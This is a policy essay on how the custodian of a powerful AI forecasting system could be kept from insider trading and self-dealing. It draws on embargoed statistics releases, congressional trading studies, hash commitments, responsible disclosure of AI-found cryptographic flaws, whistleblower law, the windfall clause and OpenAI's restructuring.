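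### The locked room

The department responded by keeping everyone who knew the figures inside a locked room until the public had them too. Bernard's *Under Lock And Key* describes how this worked in 2007. Around midnight, armed guards took up their posts and staff disconnected the telephone and computer lines. Wire and lead clasps held the window shades shut. The statisticians decrypted the data from the states only after the room was secured, so nobody could have known the national figure earlier. Each statistician studied the data alone before they agreed on an estimate.

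Reporters entered at 6:45 a.m. and wrote their stories with no connection to the outside. The secretary of agriculture came in at 8:00, signed the report and learned what was in it. A staff member restored the connections at 8:29, and the report went out at 8:30. If someone had to leave in an emergency, an armed guard stayed with them until the release. The National Agricultural Statistics Service ended reporters' early access in August 2018, citing faster communications and electronic trading.

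A custodian could treat some forecasts the same way. It could collect questions about drug trials and harvests, run them overnight in a sealed room and publish every answer at 8:30. This would not suit a chemist who spends months asking questions that each depend on the last answer. The custodian would also have to block the same questions outside the room, or an insider could ask the predictor about a trial a week earlier. A drug-trial forecast is even easier to smuggle out than a cotton figure, because a single prearranged signal can mean that the trial will fail.

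The release system needs protection too. Britain's budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, acknowledged that it accidentally made its forecast accessible too early on Budget day in November 2025 (OBR, 2025). The web address followed the previous year's pattern, so people could guess it. The BBC (2025) reports that the forecaster's server received 44 unsuccessful requests for the document between 5:16 and 11:30 that morning. The document stayed online for 33 minutes after the first successful request.

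Leaders who receive a figure early can also release it. In January 2026 President Trump posted a graphic based on the monthly jobs figures the night before they were published. CBS News reported that a White House official called this inadvertent. "When people give me things, I post them," Trump told reporters. Erica Groshen, a former head of the agency that compiles the figures, told Newsday that early disclosure can in theory bring fines or jail, but that past breaches had typically brought little punishment.

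### Prices that moved before the news

Britain ended ministers' early access to official statistics in July 2017, which gave economists a chance to measure how such access affects prices. The number of people who saw the GDP figures in advance had grown from about ten in 2006 to about 50 by 2015. More than 100 received the unemployment figures early, according to The Independent's *Office for National Statistics ends controversial 24 hour 'pre-release' of data*.

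Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, studied the pound-dollar exchange rate from 2012 to 2019. For each release they calculated the surprise, which is the official figure minus the median professional forecast, divided by its standard deviation. They estimated how strongly the exchange rate moved in the direction of the surprise during the 90 minutes before the release and the five minutes after it.

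If nobody trades on advance knowledge of a figure, the price shouldn't move in the direction of the surprise before publication. Until July 2017, the pound did move this way before three of the four official releases that affected it: consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales. On average, about 42% of the price movement came before publication, most clearly in the last half hour. When retail sales beat forecasts by one standard deviation, the pound rose by about 0.22%, and nearly half of that rise came early. The pound showed no such drift before two surveys from a private firm, which officials did not see in advance.

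After early access ended, the drift shrank by about 94%, and the reaction at the moment of release grew by 32%. Over the same period, the market's reaction to the private surveys and American statistics weakened, so a general change in trading doesn't explain the result.

This is strong evidence of leaks but not proof, because prices can't show who traded. Some traders might have forecast the figures well from public data or satellite images, but they are unlikely to have lost that skill in the same month that ministers lost their early access. The period after the change covers only 30 releases of each statistic. An earlier study by Kurov, Georg Strasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States. From 2008 to 2014, prices drifted before nine of 20 market-moving announcements, and the drift was stronger where release procedures were less secure.

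Defenders of early access say it gives ministers time to prepare before they comment on the figures, and an earlier Cabinet Office review had decided to keep it. But in 2017 John Pullinger, the National Statistician, concluded that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefit. The Office for National Statistics still allows exceptions but promises to publish details of each one. A custodian that has to brief a health ministry about an epidemic could similarly publish the names of everyone it told early.

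### Do members of Congress beat the market?

The best-studied rule on disclosing holdings is in the STOCK Act, the 2012 law that also bars members of Congress from trading on what they learn at work. Members must report a trade above $1,000 within 30 days of learning about it and within 45 days of the trade itself. Before the Act, they reported trades once a year.

Researchers disagree about whether members of Congress have an advantage in trading. In 2004, Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues estimated that shares US senators bought in the 1990s beat the market by about 0.85 percentage points a month. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found in 2013 that members' portfolios trailed the market, and Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues reached a consistent result for trades after the STOCK Act. Chen and Sacerdote (2026), in *Capital in the Capitol*, extended the data to every member and their immediate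 families from 2012 to 2023 and found that their portfolios, on average, at best matched the market. Members tended to hold what financial professionals recommended and to time their trades with the mood of small investors on social media.

An average over hundreds of people can hide a few who do very well. In *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, Wei and Zhou (2025) compared congressional leaders with ordinary members of similar age, gender, party, chamber and tenure. Before the leaders were promoted, both groups invested badly. Afterwards, the leaders' trades beat their peers' by nearly 50 percentage points a year. Leaders did better when their party controlled the chamber, and they tended to sell before companies faced investigations or hearings. Companies whose shares they bought went on to receive more federal contracts, so some leaders may have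 helped cause the events they profited from.

Only 20 lawmakers traded both before and after becoming leaders, so a few lucky investments could explain much of the gap. The data also begin in the mid-1990s, long before the STOCK Act. But the result is consistent with Chen and Sacerdote's, because 20 people barely affect the average for Congress. A custodian that checked only whether its staff as a whole beat the market could likewise miss a founder who did.

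### Whether late reports deter anyone

A member of Congress who reports a trade late typically faces a $200 fine, which Congress often waives. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* (Hutton, Shu and Song, 2025, preliminary draft) found that members reported about 13% of trades late between 2013 and 2023. In the months before elections, when opponents and journalists pay most attention, the share was 15.9%, compared with 11.5% at other times. The trades that members disclosed in those months were also 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points less profitable. Retiring members showed no such pattern.

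One representative sold Boeing shares weeks before his committee published a highly critical report about the company. He disclosed the sale only after winning re-election by 333 votes.

Members seem to fear voters much more than the fine. Disclosure affects their behaviour, but some hide profitable trades until after the election instead of giving them up. A report's format can also help to hide trades. *Unreadable Political Trades* (Dong, Xu and Yu, 2026), another preliminary draft, sorts 5,113 House of Representatives filings into typed electronic files and scans of paper forms. Share purchases in the scans earned 0.33 to 0.41 percentage points more over the following one to two months than those in the typed files. This may partly reflect differences between members who file on paper and those who don't. Neither draft can include trades that nobody reported.

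Kedric Payne, an ethics specialist at the Campaign Legal Center, told Semafor that the Act had provided more transparency but had not increased public confidence in Congress. In July 2026, the House voted 232 to 198 to pass a bill restricting members' trading, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). Democrats blocked it in the Senate that September over an unrelated provision on voter identification, as Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reports.

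A 45-day deadline would be too long for a custodian. An insider who sold the drug company's shares short two weeks before the trial ended would collect her profit a month before her report was due. Executives of listed American companies have two business days to report trades in their own company's shares. If a custodian's leaders had to report all their trades that quickly, in a machine-readable format, other traders could copy them. This copying would make it harder for an insider to earn more by spreading her orders over several weeks, as she can in Kyle's model.

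### Committing to an answer without revealing it

A custodian can use a cryptographic hash function to prove later what its predictor answered without publishing the answer now. The function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the text gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

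Suppose the predictor gives its forecast of the drug trial on 1 March, and the trial fails on 30 April.

1. On 1 March the custodian writes a record m: "No. 418, 1 March. The final trial succeeds: 0.10."
2. It generates a secret random number r, 256 bits long.
3. It computes the hash c = H(r, m) and publishes c somewhere it can't edit later, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain.
4. After the trial ends, it publishes m and r.
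5. Anyone can compute H(r, m) and compare the result with c. If the custodian had changed 0.10 to 0.50, the two would not match.

The random number, r, prevents outsiders from finding the forecast by guessing. Without it, an outsider who knew the format of the records could hash one version for each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and find the forecast in at most 101 attempts. Adding r means she would have to try about 10⁷⁷ possible values of it for each percentage.

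If investigators later discover that an employee sold the shares short on 2 March, the commitment proves that the forecast existed the day before, and the custodian can't claim that the predictor answered 50%. But the commitment doesn't prevent the sale, because insiders can trade on the forecast for 60 days while the public sees only 64 characters that don't reveal it.

A commitment also can't show who read the output, or even that the predictor produced it, since a person could have typed the record. It proves that the text existed by 1 March, but an insider might have asked the same question in February, traded, and only then made the official query.

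The custodian could also cheat by committing to both 10% and 90% and revealing only the one that looked right afterwards. To prevent this, it would have to number its records and reveal every one by a fixed date, so that a withheld record would leave a gap in the numbering. With many records, it can use a Merkle tree. The software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until one hash is left. Publishing that hash commits the custodian to the whole day's records. To reveal one record out of a million, it needs to publish only that record and about 20 other hashes.

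The query log could go into the same tree, with the name of everyone who opened each answer. An auditor could then check that nobody had altered or deleted entries since that day.

Commitments could also help an employee sell the predictor's answers. She could secretly commit to twenty of them, reveal them after the events, and so prove to a hedge fund that her next one was worth buying.

### Outputs too dangerous to publish

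Simultaneous release does not work for the outputs that a custodian most needs to keep secret. If the predictor finds a flaw in the encryption that banks rely on, publishing it immediately would help thieves. But while the custodian keeps it secret, everyone who knows about it can bet against the banks' shares. More dangerous findings may have to stay secret for longer, which would give those people more time to trade.

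Anthropic handled a milder case in 2026. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Its designers included researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, though larger versions remained impractical to break.

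Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers on an unspecified day in June, four to eight weeks before publishing it on 28 July. US government and industry partners also received advance copies. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme from consideration.

Besides safety, the need to check a result can be a good reason for delay. Anthropic needed two researchers and nearly a month to become confident that another of the model's attacks, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, was correct. An insider would have struggled to profit from the HAWK finding, because no one was using HAWK yet. If the flaw had been in a system that banks already used, many more people would have needed advance warning so that they could replace it. A more serious flaw could therefore give more people a chance to trade on it. Anthropic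 acknowledges that nobody has settled how researchers should handle an attack with immediate effects, and asks academia, government and industry to help decide.

A custodian could make such delays harder to abuse. It could publish a hash of the finding on the day of the discovery, so that outsiders could later measure the delay. It could list everyone who receives an advance copy and have them agree not to make related trades. It could also set a publication deadline in advance. Google's Project Zero, for example, generally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

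A recipe for a more infectious virus never becomes safe to publish. For findings like that, outside inspectors with security clearance would have to read the output on the public's behalf, and the people with access would need especially strict limits on what they own. Someone other than the custodian's leaders should also decide which outputs count as dangerous. A leader who had bet on the drug trial could argue, perhaps correctly, that publishing the forecast would make patients drop out before the trial produced a result.

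A custodian whose AI system is good at breaking codes might find two texts with the same hash, which would let it commit to one and later reveal the other. Mythos Preview has already slightly improved attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function that researchers publicly broke in 2017. A custodian could reassure outsiders by publishing two hashes of each record, made with unrelated functions.

### Protecting people who report self-dealing

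A colleague may know about leaks that the records miss. Under the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, if she reports them and her information leads the SEC to impose more than $1 million in penalties, the SEC must pay her 10% to 30% of what it collects. Suppose an insider illegally made $12 million on the drug trial. The SEC could recover that profit and seek a penalty of up to three times as much. If it collected the full $48 million, her award would be between $4.8 million and $14.4 million. The CFTC runs a similar programme, which could cover bets on event contracts.

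The Dodd-Frank Act also lets a whistleblower sue an employer who punishes her, and claim double back pay. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that this protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone fired after telling only her manager has to rely on other laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers internal reports of securities fraud, but mainly at listed companies and their contractors. An SEC rule forbids employers from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency.

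These laws help least against leaders. They protect employees who reasonably believe that somebody has broken securities law, but a founder who trades with the board's approval may not have broken it. It is also unclear whether they cover reports about a director who steers the predictor towards her own startup. Other laws fill part of the gap. Federal law protects employees of most federal contractors and grant recipients who report an abuse of authority connected with the contract or grant, which might include such steering at a custodian with US government money. California protects employees who report any suspected violation of law to the authorities or a supervisor. Another California law, in effect since January 2026, protects certain staff at AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but private enrichment would seldom qualify.

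The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including financial markets. Organisations with at least 50 workers must set up an internal channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and respond within about three months. A whistleblower may also go straight to the authorities. She can go public if they fail to act in time, or if the public faces imminent danger. If her employer dismisses her after she reports, the employer must prove that it had another reason. Since August 2026 the directive has also protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

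The directive doesn't require rewards. But EU insider-dealing law doesn't depend on deceiving an employer, so a colleague in Berlin could report some trades that board approval would make lawful in California. She would have the same difficulty as an American in reporting a startup deal that broke no listed law.

Anonymity is hard to preserve in either place. A custodian that lets only six people, including the founder, see its most sensitive outputs has fewer insiders to watch, but if one of them reports the founder, the founder has only five people to suspect.

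## Sharing the gains with the public

Benefit-sharing is a binding arrangement that gives people outside the custodian part of the gains from the predictor, or access to it. The public can receive its share without anyone having to prove what an insider knew. But a rule that shares the custodian's profits does not cover what an employee earns in secret.

Suppose the custodian promises to give away half its profits. If it sells the drug company's shares itself and earns the $12 million that Kyle's model predicts, the public gets $6 million. If an employee secretly makes the trade instead, she keeps the whole $12 million.

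The promise can even make self-dealing more attractive to a leader. The founder who owned 20% of a startup and 30% of the custodian lost $4.5 million when the custodian gave the startup a $45 million discount. If the custodian gives away a fraction τ of its profits, her stake in the custodian entitles her to less of each dollar it earns. A discount of T then changes her wealth by

(s − (1 − τ) × c) × T,

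where s and c are her shares of the startup and the custodian. With τ at one half, she gains (0.20 − 0.15) × $45 million = $2.25 million. She profits from the deal whenever the custodian gives away more than a third of its profits. The incentive disappears if the startup has to give away the same fraction, but a company in which she owns only a fifth would probably not have signed the promise.

### The windfall clause

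The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits comes from O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. The clause compares a company's annual pre-tax profits with gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, and treats 1% of it as the rough threshold for a windfall. The rates rise in brackets, as in an income tax. In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

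| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profits. The higher rates apply only to the profits within each bracket, so the company always keeps more by earning more. The small payments below 1% would give everyone practice and make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

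The rates are only illustrative, but they show how rarely the clause would matter. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, and only Saudi Aramco's exceeded 0.1%. Alphabet probably exceeded 0.1% in 2025, when its net income was about $132 billion and world output was roughly $117 trillion. A custodian that earned $100 billion a year from its predictor would owe nothing. It would need nearly 100,000 trades a year like the one on the drug trial to reach the 1% threshold by trading alone.

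### Why directors could lawfully sign

A company's directors have to act in its interests, which raises doubts about whether they can promise away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly consider the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there rarely second-guess business decisions, and they allow corporate gifts of a reasonable size. They use the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable.

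A payment under the clause could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. They suppose a company has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost in today's terms at about $649 million. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting, whereas the more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. In return, the company might recruit staff more easily and face less risk of a government seizing its assets.

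They compare the clause to share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a company worth about $100 million, but the options were worth far less when he received them.

This defence works only for a company that signs early. If the chance of a windfall were 50%, the expected cost would be about $32 billion, and shareholders would have a much stronger case against the directors. A custodian should therefore sign before it knows how good its predictor is.

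Once signed, the promise would probably bind the company. The organisation receiving the money could agree to do something in return, such as setting up aid programmes, which would make the promise an ordinary contract. American courts often enforce promises to charity even when the charity gives nothing in return, though California and New York require someone to have acted on the promise. A shareholder who asked a court to stop the payments would probably fail, because stopping them would hurt innocent recipients.

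### Ways out of the promise

To keep a company from avoiding the clause by moving its profits elsewhere, O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the parent company and all its subsidiaries together. They also doubt that a company would sell its AI to another that hasn't signed the clause. Selling for less than the AI is worth would be a bad deal, and selling for its full value would produce a profit that the clause covers.

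This reply assumes that directors want the highest price. A founder who owns most of the buyer may prefer a low one, and the clause would then raise very little. Such a sale would breach her duties to the company, but the clause would then be relying on other rules to prevent self-dealing.

Profits are also easy to postpone, since a company can spend its income on research and report losses for years. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on market value instead, which executives have less reason to understate. The company might then owe money in a year without profits, however. Revenue is harder to postpone, but companies count it differently. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners such as Microsoft. A charity or government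 laboratory that runs a predictor may have no profits, so the clause would need a different measure for it.

A company rich enough to owe a windfall payment would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might bribe or threaten judges, or simply win in court. They suggest requiring the company to pay the recipients' legal fees and to give them any AI that would help it win. Under this rule, a custodian would have to let its opponents use the predictor to forecast the judge's ruling.

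*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies racing to build powerful AI. In the model, companies benefited from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of scenarios, and rarely wanted to leave after learning how strong their rivals were. But the model treats each company as a single actor, so it leaves out the case of a founder who gains personally by breaking the company's promise.

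OpenAI's record is less encouraging. O'Keefe and colleagues, whose research OpenAI helped fund, cited its profit cap as a precedent. The cap limited OpenAI's first outside investors to 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, which put no limit on returns. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. The cap lasted about six years and ended before it had redirected any windfall.

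If the custodian's leaders choose who receives the public's share, they could use it to win favours. American courts have seldom objected when managers direct company gifts to causes they like. O'Keefe and colleagues list possible safeguards, such as electing some of the decision-makers, requiring two people to approve each payment and letting members of the public sue over mismanagement. They would welcome a well-designed global tax instead, but expect national taxes to benefit mainly the company's home country.

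Even a windfall clause that worked perfectly would leave the AI in private hands because, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, it distributes profits but not control. It compensates the public for the custodian's power but reduces only the part of that power that comes from wealth.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company in October 2025 in exchange for the old cap. The stake was worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The foundation also got the right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Sacra reports that OpenAI hopes to go public by 2027 at a valuation above $1 trillion, which would make a 26% stake worth more than $260 billion.

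Ignoring taxes, an owner of 26% of the company has a claim on more of its profits than the windfall clause would collect, unless those profits exceed about 13% of world output. The stake also has value before any windfall. But only money that the Foundation spends, or raises by selling shares, reaches the public.

The Foundation could sell all its shares in the company except a special Class N share and still keep control. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that this share gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles don't define. Bracy presents this arrangement as a risk for investors. The public might find it reassuring, because a charity with no other shares to protect would have less reason to put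 profit first.

Critics object that the same people run the OpenAI Foundation and the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are the computer scientist Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general. The review says that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not their intent.

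It also points to directors' outside interests. Adam D'Angelo, like Altman, held shares in the chip maker Cerebras. Bret Taylor, the chair who vouched for Altman's openness in court, runs Sierra, which OpenAI calls a "Frontier Partner". Few directors can therefore judge a colleague's outside interests without having some of their own, though none of this proves that anyone acted improperly.

OpenAI argues in its defence that the nonprofit still controls the company and now has far more money for its mission. Ordinary shares make it easier to raise capital, and the Foundation's stake becomes more valuable if the company grows. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also allowed the restructuring, on conditions they can enforce. Bracy reports that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

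The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a reason to oppose self-dealing. If OpenAI gave a director's startup a $45 million discount, the Foundation would bear $11.7 million of the cost. But the Foundation's directors would personally lose nothing, and one of them might own the startup. The Class N share could reduce the power of OpenAI's leaders if independent people used it. But because nine directors sit on both boards, the shares are mainly compensation.

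### A share of customers' discoveries

A custodian could also claim part of what other people earn by using its predictor. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that AI was moving into fields such as drug discovery and energy. She predicted that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and prices tied to results would "share in the value created". Efrati covered the idea for The Information in *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries*. Some users feared that OpenAI would claim their inventions.

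The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this. He said that the company would not take a share from individual users, and that Friar had meant partnerships with large organisations interested in such deals. The plan still covered those partnerships.

There is a reasonable case for charging royalties. A small laboratory that can't afford $5 million for access to a predictor might agree to give up 5% of sales from any drug it finds. The custodian would then profit openly when its customers succeed. It would also need good records of who asked what, which could help expose self-dealing by insiders. But a royalty moves money towards the custodian, so it is closer to the opposite of benefit-sharing. It also gives the custodian a reason to prioritize whoever pays the highest percentage.

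### Trading access for benefits

Countries have tried to trade access to their genetic resources for a share of the benefits. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty that took effect in 2014, lets a country require foreign researchers to get its consent before they collect plants, animals or microbes. The two sides then agree on how to share any benefits, such as royalties, training or joint research.

More than 130 countries have joined the protocol, though the United States has not. The agreements have produced less money than supporters hoped, and national laws under the protocol have delayed some shipments of flu viruses to laboratories that needed them. A company can often avoid the rules by downloading a genetic sequence instead of collecting a sample. In 2025 the UN's biodiversity convention opened the Cali Fund to collect payments from companies that profit from such sequences, but the payments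 are voluntary and companies paid in very little that year.

A narrower scheme for influenza has done better. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians might not have been able to afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, under which countries share flu viruses and companies share some of the benefits. According to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, manufacturers that use WHO's flu surveillance network make an annual payment. Companies and laboratories that receive the viruses also sign contracts promising benefits such as vaccines.

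By the end of 2025 the scheme had collected $350 million and signed more than 100 contracts, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts reserve about 11% of future pandemic flu vaccine production and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Huvos, in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the scheme the only functioning global system of its kind for public health, though she runs it and so has an interest in praising it. The payments have been made, but the vaccine promises are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. When one comes, governments may keep vaccines for their own citizens, as India did in 2021 when it restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccines that poorer countries were counting on.

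WHO's members are now trying to extend the idea to other dangerous pathogens through a Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their vaccines, treatments and tests to WHO as they produced them, and reserve up to another 10% at affordable prices, according to South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries. But countries left the detailed rules to an annex, and the agreement can't take effect until they finish the annex.

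Countries negotiating the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models. African countries want the countries that supply samples and genetic data to keep control of them, and want users to accept binding obligations before they get access. The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible terms. It fears that strict contracts at the earliest stage of research would slow the work and push companies to get their data elsewhere.

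In September, developing countries called almost unanimously for binding contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). An EU negotiator had just warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). In November, Algeria, speaking for African countries, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The latest target for finalizing the agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

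Hospitals and governments could demand free queries or a share of revenue in exchange for patient records and trial data that the predictor's custodian would like to train on. They have the most bargaining power before they hand over the data, because removing data from a trained model is difficult. But if the custodian can learn nearly as much from published papers, it can refuse their terms, much as a vaccine company can ignore the demands of a country whose virus sequence is already online.

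### Giving the public access to the predictor

Sharing access can reduce an insider's profits, which sharing money can't do. If people at nine other organisations also had the drug-trial forecast and traded on it independently, an insider's expected profit in Kyle's model would fall from $12 million to about $0.7 million. The ten traders together would still take about $7 million from everyone else, so giving access to a few organisations mostly helps those organisations. If everyone had the forecast, the share price would already be about $16, and no one could profit by trading on it.

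One way to share access is to reserve part of the predictor's computing time, perhaps a tenth, for questions asked on the public's behalf. An independent panel would choose the questions and publish the answers to everyone at once. It could ask about the drug trial, for example, so that patients learned of the 10% forecast before they enrolled. This arrangement reduces the custodian's power if the panel can query the predictor directly and the custodian can't refuse a question or see it in advance. If the custodian picks the questions, the public gets some answers, but the custodian still controls what the public can learn. An insider could also still trade on subjects the panel hadn't asked about, and there would be many of these because there are thousands of listed companies.

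The custodian could also give priority to neglected diseases, such as sleeping sickness, which mostly affect people too poor to attract drug companies. Scientists who study these diseases are among those who can't use Isomorphic's exclusive IsoDDE system. This might do more good per query than anything else the custodian does, and it would cost little because those queries would seldom have earned much. But it would also take almost no power away from the custodian, which would keep its advantage wherever there is money to be made. Somebody else would also have to pay for trials of any resulting drugs.

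A third option is staged release, in which the custodian gives outsiders each version of the predictor after a fixed delay. Suppose the public has last year's version, and it gives the drug trial a 20% chance of success. If traders believe it, the share price falls to

0.2 × $70 + 0.8 × $10 = $22.

The custodian's newest version still gives a forecast of 10%, which makes the share worth $16. An insider's advantage has shrunk from $24 a share to $6, even though outsiders never see the newest forecast. The older version would also let other chemists find some of the promising compounds, though too late for any that the custodian had already patented. Unlike a compulsory licence, staged release helps outsiders find what the custodian has kept secret.

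Staged release takes more power from the custodian than the other two options, so the custodian's leaders have the most reason to delay it. They could say that the next version is too dangerous to share, and they might be right. The custodian could deposit each version with an outside trustee, who would release it on the agreed date unless an independent safety body objected. That body could hold back only the dangerous abilities, so that a risk in virology wouldn't be a reason to keep drug-trial forecasts private.
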